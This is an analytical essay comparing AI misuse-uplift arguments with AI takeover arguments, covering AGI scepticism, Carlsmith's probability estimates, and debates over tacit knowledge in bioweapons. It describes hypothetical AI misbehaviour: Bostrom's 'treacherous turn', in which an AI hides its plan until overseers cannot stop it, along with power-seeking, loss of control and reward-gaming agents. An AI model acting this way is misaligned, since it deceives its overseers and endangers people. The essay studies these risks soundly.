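# Why AI misuse arguments persuade people who doubt AGI, and what followed in policy

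## Misuse arguments, takeover arguments and people who doubt AGI

Warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe rest mostly on two arguments. The *misuse uplift argument* is that an AI system could make a malicious person more able to cause serious harm, whatever the system's own goals or nature. The *takeover argument* is that capable AI systems with goals of their own could take power from humans. The belief that machines will not match human intelligence for a very long time, if ever, is an obvious reason to dismiss the takeover argument but not the misuse argument. One might therefore expect misuse arguments to persuade people who reject takeover arguments, and to have more political influence, but whether this happened is an empirical question.

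### The two arguments

Spear phishing is a simple example of misuse. A fraudster who wants an employee's password writes a message that seems to come from a colleague. To do it well, he has to choose a worthwhile target, research the target's social and professional circle, and write in a plausible tone. That takes skilled labour, so most fraudsters send crude messages to thousands of people instead. Brundage, Avin and colleagues pointed out in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that if software did part of the research and writing, more people could attempt the attack, on many more targets, and the attacker might not need to speak the victim's language. The software could do this without having goals of its own or being good at anything else.

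*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means. A model that repeats what a search engine would find gives little uplift, even if its output looks alarming. Much of the policy debate concerns uplift towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a comparison of national rules, defines CBRN uplift as AI "significantly increasing the capability" of states or other groups to develop or use such weapons.

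The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an example of AI takeover in a passage that circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Engineers give an AI the goal of making their project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by behaving well, so it answers questions helpfully and earns money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would serve the goal better. If people can still stop it, it may hide the idea until they no longer can. Bostrom calls this switch the *treacherous turn*. Nobody in the example intends harm, and every test before the switch gives reassuring results.

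The sponsor has suffered an extreme case of *loss of control*, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines the term in nearly the same way. According to the paper, current systems are not yet capable enough for this to happen, though there is growing evidence of the relevant abilities. The paper also includes slow versions, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Its account of loss of control overlaps with misuse, since a person could cause it on purpose by releasing a highly autonomous system.

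Artificial general intelligence (*AGI*) is a system that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. Vold and Harris's *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes general intelligence as using one core set of cognitive resources for a wide range of tasks. A system could plausibly meet one of these definitions but not the other.

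Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article addressed to AGI sceptics, makes the plainest case for keeping AGI out of the misuse argument. A model with strong biological skills could help a malicious expert develop a new bioweapon. Other models could help attackers damage computer systems at scale, or help amateurs build a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. None of these models would have to be good at anything else. The article grants that loss of control does depend on AGI.

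Both halves of that claim are open to dispute. Vold and Harris review arguments that a narrow system could also escape control with terrible results if people had put it in charge of something critical enough, such as stock markets or military decisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats CBRN uplift as a risk of advanced general-purpose AI, not of narrow systems. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a system can be general-purpose and still fall far short of AGI. A chatbot that handles both recipes and chemistry homework is general-purpose, and someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy can still worry that such a chatbot could help people make chemical weapons.

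### What AGI sceptics reject

An *AGI sceptic* doubts that AGI is near, that present methods can produce it, or that the idea makes sense. These are different doubts, and they bear on different parts of the takeover argument. The research group behind AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets that argument out in four steps:

- People will build AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals autonomously.
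- People will not work out how to give those agents goals compatible with human welfare.
- The agents will be highly competent, and so will gain the power to achieve their goals.
- AIs will therefore control most of the future, and will steer it against long-run human interests.

Each step is a forecast, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has put a probability on each step of a similar argument. Vold and Harris reconstruct a weaker argument. In it, they say it is *possible* to build an AI with a decisive advantage over human intelligence, and that we may not be able to control such an AI. Its intelligence would not determine its goals, and almost any goal would give it reason to acquire resources that humans also need. They conclude only that such a threat is possible, and they call its probability very low. A sceptic may reject the forecast but accept the possibility, and many disputes about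 AGI go wrong because the two sides are discussing different versions of the argument.

People who think AGI is distant can draw some of their best support from Bostrom, who observed that since the 1940s the expected date of human-level machines has receded by about one year per year, and has usually been about twenty years away. He added, correctly, that failed predictions do not show such machines to be impossible. Someone who holds this view can accept every premise in Vold and Harris and reject only the urgency. The essay *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) contains the standard reply, that a delay of many decades leaves the underlying concern unchanged. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, had already complained that newspaper critics who pointed to the limits of existing AI missed this, since the safety problem might be hard enough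 to need decades of work. The reply is logically sound, but it is less useful to a minister who has time for only one bill this year.

Others think that *present methods* cannot reach AGI. One is François Chollet, who created a well-known test of abstract reasoning for AI systems. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats his 2024 complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years through the industry's fixation on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. His complaint implies that he thinks AGI is achievable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is another long-standing critic of these models. Doubt about present methods was common among researchers at least until recently. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 respondents to a March 2025 survey by the Association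 for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. That figure is now more than a year and a half old, and it doesn't show how many respondents doubted that AGI could be achieved by other methods.

These researchers reject the step about competence as a forecast about the systems that companies are now building, but they leave open that some other method might work. A more radical doubt is whether such competence is possible at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quoted in 2015, suggested that every sort of intelligence might run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, in which case a machine might know far more than we do without being vastly cleverer. Who counts as a sceptic can change over time, and Bengio has since led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which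 has a section on loss of control.

A third group finds the concept of general intelligence confused. If the term does not name one thing that a system can have more or less of, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to have a decisive advantage in it. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument against Bostrom in 2014. He wrote that "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks by means of many separate mental modules, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for a single project to race ahead of the rest of the world. The term "AGI" has not become clearer since then, and Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has slipped since only technical papers used it.

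Doubting the concept of AGI need not lead to complacency about AI. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) objected to the outsized attention that AGI and superintelligence receive, but also said that highly capable models already demand urgent governance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who treat AI as a normal technology, have also written at length about policy. Some versions of the loss-of-control worry concern narrow systems in critical roles, so rejecting the concept of AGI does not answer all of them.

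People can also reject takeover arguments for reasons other than doubt about AGI. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed Bostrom's case claim by claim. One of those claims is that even an early superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to bring any resource on earth, including humans, under its control. Someone who expects AGI next year could still find that hard to believe.

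Very little of this seems to carry over to misuse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl*, says deep learning has given us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". The misuse argument requires only impressive abilities. A sceptic who wants to resist it has to argue that the abilities are not impressive in the dangerous fields, or that the attacker could have managed as well without them. People can test these claims about laboratories and criminals without first settling what intelligence is.

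### How the arguments came apart

The danger in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes from one source, an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The book's argument depends heavily on this jump being sudden. If capability rises gradually, weak systems with bad goals should reveal themselves while engineers can still correct them, and no single system should get far ahead of its rivals. With a sudden jump, engineers would not get that chance. Critics, including Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace, therefore disputed the jump. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster, which counts against the idea that an AI able to do AI research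 would improve very rapidly.

Brundage reported these objections in his review, though he admired the book and thought it had made the risk impossible to ignore. Three years later he was the lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. It had 26 authors, from places including universities, OpenAI, a digital-rights group and a security firm. The report covered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. It explicitly distinguished this subject from AI safety, which it took to be about unintended harm. Its examples came from digital security (phishing, automated hacking), physical security (drones carrying explosives) and political security (surveillance, faked video).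 Biological weapons, Transformer's first example, did not have a domain of their own.

Brundage and colleagues mostly declined to comment on AGI. They expected AI to play central roles in security well before it could outperform humans at everything, just as it already had commercial uses even though it couldn't do most of the work people do. They acknowledged many disagreements among themselves but still recommended action. This is a small early example of a group agreeing on what to do about misuse without agreeing on where AI was heading. It is weak evidence about sceptics in general, because people who join a workshop on malicious AI already think the subject is worth their time. Brundage and colleagues also did not think misuse would be limited to narrow systems. In their conclusion they imagined far more capable ones to which anybody might "just add your own goals".

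Adamczewski (2019) gave an early account of the drift in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written at the Governance of AI Programme in Oxford. He found that *Superintelligence* combined three features. The danger comes from the *alignment problem*, the difficulty of giving an AI goals that match human values; AI capability jumps suddenly; and existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably final, is a likely result. Newer arguments had dropped one or more of these. Grace and the researcher Paul Christiano dropped the jump but kept the alignment problem. They argued that even under gradual progress, misaligned systems spread through the economy could cause human values to lose their influence over the future. Other writers dropped the alignment problem too. They warned that people might misuse AI, that it might make war between great powers more likely, or that competition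 might erode what humans value. None of these arguments depends crucially on a sudden jump in capability.

Adamczewski had two reservations about the newer arguments. They had generally been made in less detail than the old one, and the risks that had nothing to do with alignment were rarely existential in scale. Later work could supply the detail missing in early 2019, but the reservation about scale is harder to answer. Vold and Harris reached a similar view two years later, arguing that malicious use would threaten everyone only if the damage went beyond an ordinary catastrophe, and that AI would probably be just one link in the causal chain. They also found the misuse threat straightforward in theory and not particular to AI, since people can turn many technologies into weapons. The argument will be familiar to officials who have dealt with nuclear material or pathogens, which may explain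 much of its appeal, but those who accept it are accepting a smaller claim than Bostrom's.

### Assent, results and displacement

Adamczewski also complained that it was often unclear which of these arguments actually motivated the people who worked on AI risk. It is also unclear which arguments persuaded their audience. Suppose a legislator and an AGI sceptic both support a rule against AI help with bioweapons. One explanation is premise economy, the property of reaching a conclusion from few assumptions, or from assumptions that few people dispute. But they might equally have trusted the person who briefed them, or have worried about bioweapons for years before anyone mentioned AI. Signed statements and surveys can show that people agreed, but are poor guides to why. Finding the cause requires experiments that show different arguments to otherwise similar readers.

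Opinion data are nearly useless for judging whether agreement with misuse arguments changed policy, because people agree to many things that never become law. The evidence is in statutes, bills and the mandates of government bodies, and in the order in which they appeared. Even a law that names CBRN weapons shows only that lawmakers acted on that risk, which they might have done without the misuse argument.

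*What did it displace?* Displacement means that one risk received attention or money that would otherwise have gone to another. It is the hardest of the three to test because we cannot observe what would have happened without the shift. A surge of interest in bioweapons is not enough to show displacement, since interest in loss of control may have surged too. Showing it requires figures for both risks over the same years and some reason to believe that the total was fixed.

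## What each argument assumes, and what fewer assumptions can and cannot do

An AGI sceptic can reject the takeover argument and still accept the misuse argument because the two rest on different premises. The misuse argument rests on fewer premises, but that alone doesn't make it stronger.

### The takeover argument in six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith divided the takeover argument into six premises and gave each a probability. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, and left for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025.

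The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world, and those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people.

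Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Carlsmith reported their final answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. All the premises are about the period up to 2070, and the forecasters estimated the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones were true.

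| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage between them. | 65% | 25% |
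| 5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied together | about 5% | about 0.2% |

Carlsmith asked readers to treat his numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, and *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* repeats the higher figure. The numbers in both columns predate the AI systems of the last three years, so they are more useful for showing how the argument works than as current forecasts.

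If an AGI sceptic agrees with Carlsmith about everything except the first premise, and gives that premise a probability of 5% instead of 65%, the combined probability becomes 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.4%. This makes the conclusion thirteen times less likely, even though the sceptic hasn't disputed anything about alignment.

The first premise is about APS systems rather than AGI. An APS system has to beat the best humans at some powerful set of tasks, but not at most intellectual tasks. The superforecasters gave APS systems an 80% chance of being feasible by 2070 but gave AGI only 40%. Carlsmith noted that these answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, though he left open whether the difference could justify so large a gap. Someone who objects to the concept of general intelligence therefore does not yet have a reason to lower the probability of the first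 premise to 5%, although someone who thinks machines will never plan competently in the real world does.

Unlike the AGI sceptics, who doubt the early premises of the takeover argument, the superforecasters rejected it because of the later ones. They were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less confident about the last three. They expected powerful AI systems that would be hard to align, but still thought people would keep control.

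### Why the middle premises are hard to establish

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists ways to resist several of the premises. One can doubt that such powerful systems are feasible by 2070, or that the worst forms of disempowerment would follow. One can also deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe, perhaps because wiser beings might replace us. The superforecasters' 40% estimate for the sixth premise may reflect such thinking. Carlsmith gave the figure little weight because he saw the question as largely one of ethics rather than forecasting.

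Thorstad criticizes *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. This idea provides much of the support for Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe the resulting worry that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways.

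Thorstad separates three claims that often travel together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The takeover argument requires the last claim, but the first is much easier to defend. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. To get from the first claim to the last, proponents have to show that AI systems will lack anything like these restraints.

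Defenders of the takeover argument reply that engineers may fail to instil the goals they intend. Training rewards a stand-in for what people want, and the two can differ. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, began hoarding keys and ignoring chests when keys were plentiful.

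Thorstad accepts these examples but points out that many involve very simple systems, and that none is nearly as misaligned as a takeover would require. He thinks language models understand instructions too well to make such crude mistakes. When he gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system that describes good conduct in a chat might not follow it when acting. His main point does not depend on this test. It takes an argument to get from a slightly misaligned system to one willing to disempower everyone.

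### The misuse argument in three premises

The misuse uplift argument has no equally standard formulation. AI Impacts lists a version under the name "catastrophic tools". Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them; AI will speed up their development and widen access to them; so AI poses an existential risk. Policymakers usually hear something more modest, which one could set out like this:

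1. Some people would try to kill large numbers of others if they had the skill.
2. An AI system that they can get hold of will supply enough of the missing skill, beyond what they could get by other means.
3. Safeguards and other defences will not stop all of them.

If all three are true, AI makes a mass-casualty attack more likely. None of the premises requires an APS system. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 case in which researchers made an AI system for designing medicines generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. Turning a list of candidate molecules into a weapon would take much more work, but producing the list did not require AGI.

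The sceptic's 5% therefore doesn't enter the calculation, but the sceptic's reasons for doubting AGI may still matter. Someone who thinks current models make too many mistakes on unfamiliar problems also has reason to doubt that they could guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. Doubting AGI because "general intelligence" is a muddled concept gives no such reason. The misuse argument replaces claims about minds with claims about attackers, skills and defences, and these new claims could easily turn out to be false.

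The two arguments also concern different risks, so a person could think both are sound, or neither. Carlsmith explicitly left out scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people power, so his 5% does not cover misuse.

### What counting premises can show

If one argument uses all the premises of another and adds more, its premises cannot be more likely to all be true. In the same way, the chance of both rain and a train strike tomorrow cannot be higher than the chance of rain.

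That rule applies only when one argument's premises include all of the other's. In other cases, the number of premises is a poor guide to how likely they are to all be true. Six premises that are each 99% likely given the ones before have a 94% chance of all being true, while the single premise that a die will land on six has a 17% chance.

The rule does not apply to the takeover and misuse arguments, because none of the three misuse premises is among Carlsmith's six. Someone who thinks that terrorists are held back far less by a lack of skill than by a lack of materials and nerve can consistently reject the misuse argument and accept the whole takeover argument, though such a person may be unusual.

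The number of premises also depends on who is writing them down. Vold and Harris use four for their own takeover argument. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces his six to three:

- It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
- Safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
- The unsafe ones will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe (20%).

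The product is again about 5%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's material in another way. It claims, for example, that some AI systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

One can also split the premises of the misuse argument. The first combines the claim that would-be mass killers exist with the claim that lack of skill is what holds them back. The third covers the developer's safeguards, the police and the public health system, any of which might stop an attack. The argument then easily reaches six premises, but it is no less plausible than before.

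If "premise economy" meant only that an argument has few premises, it would depend partly on how the argument happens to be presented. The idea also requires that few people dispute those premises, and this part is more promising.

### From premises to assent

How likely a conclusion is to be true is a separate question from how many people accept it. Suppose 70% of an audience accepts any given premise, and accepting one premise makes a person no more or less likely to accept another. Then 12% (0.7⁶) would accept every premise of a six-premise argument, while 34% (0.7³), almost three times as many, would accept every premise of a three-premise argument.

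Suppose instead that the same 70% accept every premise and the other 30% reject every premise. Both arguments then have the support of 70% of the audience, so removing three premises wins over nobody. Real audiences are somewhere in between, and Field's survey of AI experts found that their beliefs cluster. The more an audience's beliefs cluster, the less support an argument gains from having fewer premises.

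Removing one unpopular premise from an argument can win over more people than removing several popular ones. Suppose 90% of the audience accept each of five premises and 40% accept a sixth, with acceptance of each premise independent of the others. Then 24% accept all six. Removing the five popular premises raises that share to 40%, while removing only the unpopular one raises it to 59%.

Many AGI sceptics doubt Carlsmith's first premise, while the superforecasters doubted his fifth. The misuse argument relies on neither premise, so in principle it could appeal to both groups, even though they disagree about how powerful AI will become. This seems to me too simple only if the premises that replace them are also unpopular. A microbiologist who has watched students fail at basic laboratory work may doubt that a chatbot can supply the missing skill as strongly as an AGI sceptic doubts the prospect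 of APS systems.

A short argument has one advantage even for a single reader. She might give each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. She should then give a chain of three premises a 51% chance of holding, and a chain of six only 26%. So she could reasonably find every step of the takeover argument likely and still think its conclusion unlikely.

People may also dismiss an argument without disputing any of its premises. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct several popular objections to existential-risk arguments, including the complaint that talk of distant catastrophe distracts from present harms. A person could accept all six of Carlsmith's premises and still make this complaint. Swoboda and colleagues find its causal claims poorly supported, including the claim that worry about catastrophe attracted money to AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold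 after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry.

### Do long arguments invite low estimates?

Defenders of the takeover argument object to multiplying probabilities in this way. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 75%, according to *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

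Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the takeover argument, thinks this mistake is common. Anyone who lists enough stages, and is too cautious to call any of them nearly certain, can make almost anything look improbable. Twenty stages at 90% each give a combined probability of 12%. As *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him, the most important error is using absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. When Silver considered the fifth stage, he should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four, which would have been evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought.

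The same error is easy to make with Carlsmith's premises. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, governments and companies have presumably been failing to control them, which is a reason to expect more failure. The superforecasters may not have allowed for this enough. Their figures for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%. The gap could also arise without a mistake, because the figures are medians across many people, and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

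Carlsmith tried to guard against this objection in several ways, including his three-premise version. He also restated the premises so that each said things would go well, and checked that his answers still agreed. He conceded that this proved little, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster means being 95% confident that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which seemed to the commenter "an awful lot of confidence".

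Yudkowsky advises giving up this style of reasoning altogether, which seems too strong. The multiplication is correct if the probabilities are properly conditional, and, as Carlsmith says, some outcomes require many things to happen. Reducing an argument to one or two premises can hide this. The extreme case is a forecast with no stages at all. In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported. A bare number like this avoids the multiple-stage fallacy, but it leaves a sceptic with no premises to examine.

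The objection applies to misuse arguments as much as to takeover arguments. A critic can list twelve things that a bioterrorist would have to get right, give each a 70% chance of success, and conclude that the attack has a 1.4% chance of working. If the later figures ignore the evidence of competence that success at the earlier steps provides, the critic has made Silver's mistake. The argument that critics divide into more steps will tend to look less likely.

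### More than one route to takeover

Another reply is that takeover could happen without all six premises being true. Carlsmith agrees, and calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, and systems that fall short of his definition might seek power anyway. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. The estimate also depends on how broadly one defines risk from misaligned AI. As a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* observed, a narrow definition lowers the estimate by counting some scenarios as AI risk in general.

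AI Impacts describes routes that do not depend on an AI system seeking power. In one, AI becomes so much better than people at making decisions that people hand most decisions over to it and lose control of the future. In another, AI makes events move so fast that people have no time to make meaningful choices. The more such routes there are, the less it should matter that any one is improbable.

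The chance that at least one route leads to disaster depends on whether the routes are independent. Ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, give a 40% chance that at least one does. But if all ten happen exactly when a single event with a 5% chance happens, the chance is still 5%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that a long list of alternatives can inflate an estimate much as a long list of requirements can shrink it. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often do not describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence.

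For an AGI sceptic, the routes depend heavily on the same assumption. Handing over most decisions to machines also requires AI far more capable than the sceptic expects, because people will not do so if the machines decide badly. Arguing that there are several routes suits the superforecasters better, since they accepted that AI would be capable enough but doubted what would follow. It gives them new ways things could go wrong once AI reaches that level.

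### The smaller conclusion

Part of the misuse argument's advantage comes from its weaker conclusion. The three premises above lead to a higher chance of mass casualties, while Carlsmith's six lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

Vold and Harris explain the difference using two measures from Bostrom: how many people a disaster affects, and how badly. An existential risk is at the extreme of both, and affects all or nearly all future generations. A disaster can be enormous without being existential. Nuclear war could kill people on an unprecedented scale, but experts think it relatively unlikely to cause extinction. If it did, this would probably happen through its effects on land and food over many years rather than through the explosions, because a weapon has to reach everyone to kill everyone directly.

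Showing that misuse could cause extinction therefore requires more premises. The weapon would have to be far worse than any that now exists, someone would have to use it, and no group of people could be isolated or protected enough to survive and recover. AI Impacts records objections to the first two premises in its discussion of the "catastrophic tools" argument: it isn't clear that people would use such a technology once they had it, or that anything deadly enough is feasible soon, even with advanced AI. Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse as one of the two main routes to extinction, and an argument on that scale assumes much more than the one about mass casualties.

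Shrinking the conclusion of the takeover argument also makes the comparison fairer. Carlsmith's first four premises are enough for a disaster that does more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. His figures for those four multiply to 13.5%. The superforecasters' figures multiply to about 10%, which is fifty times their figure for all six. Much of their resistance was therefore to the size of Carlsmith's conclusion, and much less was to the idea that AI systems might seek power and do serious damage. The smaller conclusion makes less difference for someone who doubts AGI. With the first premise at 5%, the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster is still only about 1%.

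In deciding what to do, the size of the harm counts towards giving takeover priority. If takeover has the sceptic's 0.4% probability and would kill all eight billion people, the expected toll is about 32 million. An attack with a 10% chance of happening and a toll of one million has an expected toll of 100,000. These figures are only illustrative, but on them a person could think takeover very unlikely and still rank it as the greater danger. Many people refuse to reason this way about small probabilities assembled from guesses, and the range of 1% to 40% in Carlsmith's own tests is some justification for that.

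A government can act on misuse without settling that question. It already tries to prevent attacks that would kill thousands, and its officials can support a rule against AI help with such attacks while disagreeing about everything else. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Officials would find it much harder to agree on a rule justified only by a 0.4% chance of human disempowerment.

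## How claims about minds were replaced by claims about attackers, skills and defences

Anyone who makes the takeover argument has to explain how an AI system would come to want something terrible, act on it and succeed. In the misuse argument, a person intends the harm, takes most of the steps and uses a weapon to cause it.

| In the takeover argument | In the misuse argument | Where evidence could come from |
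|---|---|---|
| The AI has a goal that conflicts with human welfare. | A person intends to kill many people. | Records of past plots, police and intelligence files |
| The AI acts on its own. | A person acts, with the AI's help. | Case studies of attackers, trials with volunteers |
| The AI is highly capable, usually across many fields. | The AI is skilled in one dangerous field. | Tests of the model in that field |
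| The AI gains decisive power over humans. | The weapon is destructive enough to cause a catastrophe. | Death tolls of past attacks and epidemics |

Only one claim in the middle column, the third, is about what AI can do. The others are about things that a counter-terrorism official already worries about. The three premises given earlier for the misuse argument bundle several of these claims together. Separated, they are:

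1. Enough people want to cause mass death.
2. Lack of knowledge is what stops them.
3. An AI model supplies knowledge that they could not otherwise get.
4. They can carry the work through without giving up, failing or getting caught.
5. Defences do not keep pace.

The second premise may not hold for states, though it is easy to take for granted. A government might leave biological weapons alone because its generals see no use for them, however much its scientists know. Cross and Carus (2025) ask whether the premise holds for states, weighing the role of technology against those of military utility and bureaucracy. For individuals and small groups, most of the dispute is about what kind of knowledge they lack.

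### Can a chatbot teach laboratory skill?

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people cannot fully put into words, such as a technician's feel for when a culture is going wrong. Past weapons programmes needed a great deal of it. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), the biodefence scholar Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that gathering information and expertise was not enough for them to succeed. Her objection to the misuse argument has nothing to do with machine minds.

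She applies it to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it, then sent samples and extensive instructions to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from Russia came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant took three more years, making five in all, and the result still differed from the original. If written instructions were not enough for trained staff with a superpower's support, a novice has little reason to expect a chatbot's instructions to be enough.

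She adds that some of the missing knowledge is held by teams, which puts a lone attacker at a particular disadvantage. A team can know how to do something that none of its members could do alone, and that knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

The usual reply is that AI models can help a user work out what went wrong, as well as recite instructions. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which models troubleshot virology procedures better than 94% of the experts tested, using knowledge that virologists consider rare. If novices normally learn by asking an experienced colleague, a model might provide some of that help.

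Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a novice cannot tell good advice from bad. AI-generated troubleshooting can contain critical errors that only an expert would notice, and even flawless advice does not give anyone hands-on skill. George Mason University (2024), summarising her views, adds that new tools, including AI, require new expertise.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, make the more radical reply that safety assessments exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This shows that a determined individual can sometimes manage difficult technical work alone. It is weaker evidence about biology, because living agents are unusually sensitive to handling and to their surroundings, and we cannot tell from one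 success how many others failed.

The evidence each side relies on most is inconclusive. Stepnogorsk was a state plant that produced a weapon in bulk several decades ago. A lone attacker would face a different task, and laboratory methods have become simpler since then. The 94% figure is also limited, because a written test can only cover knowledge that somebody managed to write down. A model could answer every question correctly without showing that it can pass on unwritten knowledge. Testing that requires watching novices try to do the work, as in the trials described in the next section.

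A middle position seems most reasonable for now. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* concludes that the risks from AI might not be transformative, but that AI could erode the tacit-knowledge barrier, especially as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that since the 1980s analysts have credited one technology after another with making expertise unnecessary. Like the failed forecasts of human-level machines, that record is a reason to be cautious about the new prediction, but it doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

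### Compared with what?

Suppose a model does teach an attacker something useful. It still matters whether he could have learned it from a library. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it. They were writing about open models, whose *weights* (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. The steps are easy to follow with the spear-phishing fraudster from earlier:

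1. Identify the threat. Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? A lone fraudster and a foreign intelligence service are different problems.
2. Establish the existing risk. How much spear phishing would there be without open models?
3. Establish the existing defences. Email filters already stop some of these messages, whoever or whatever wrote them.
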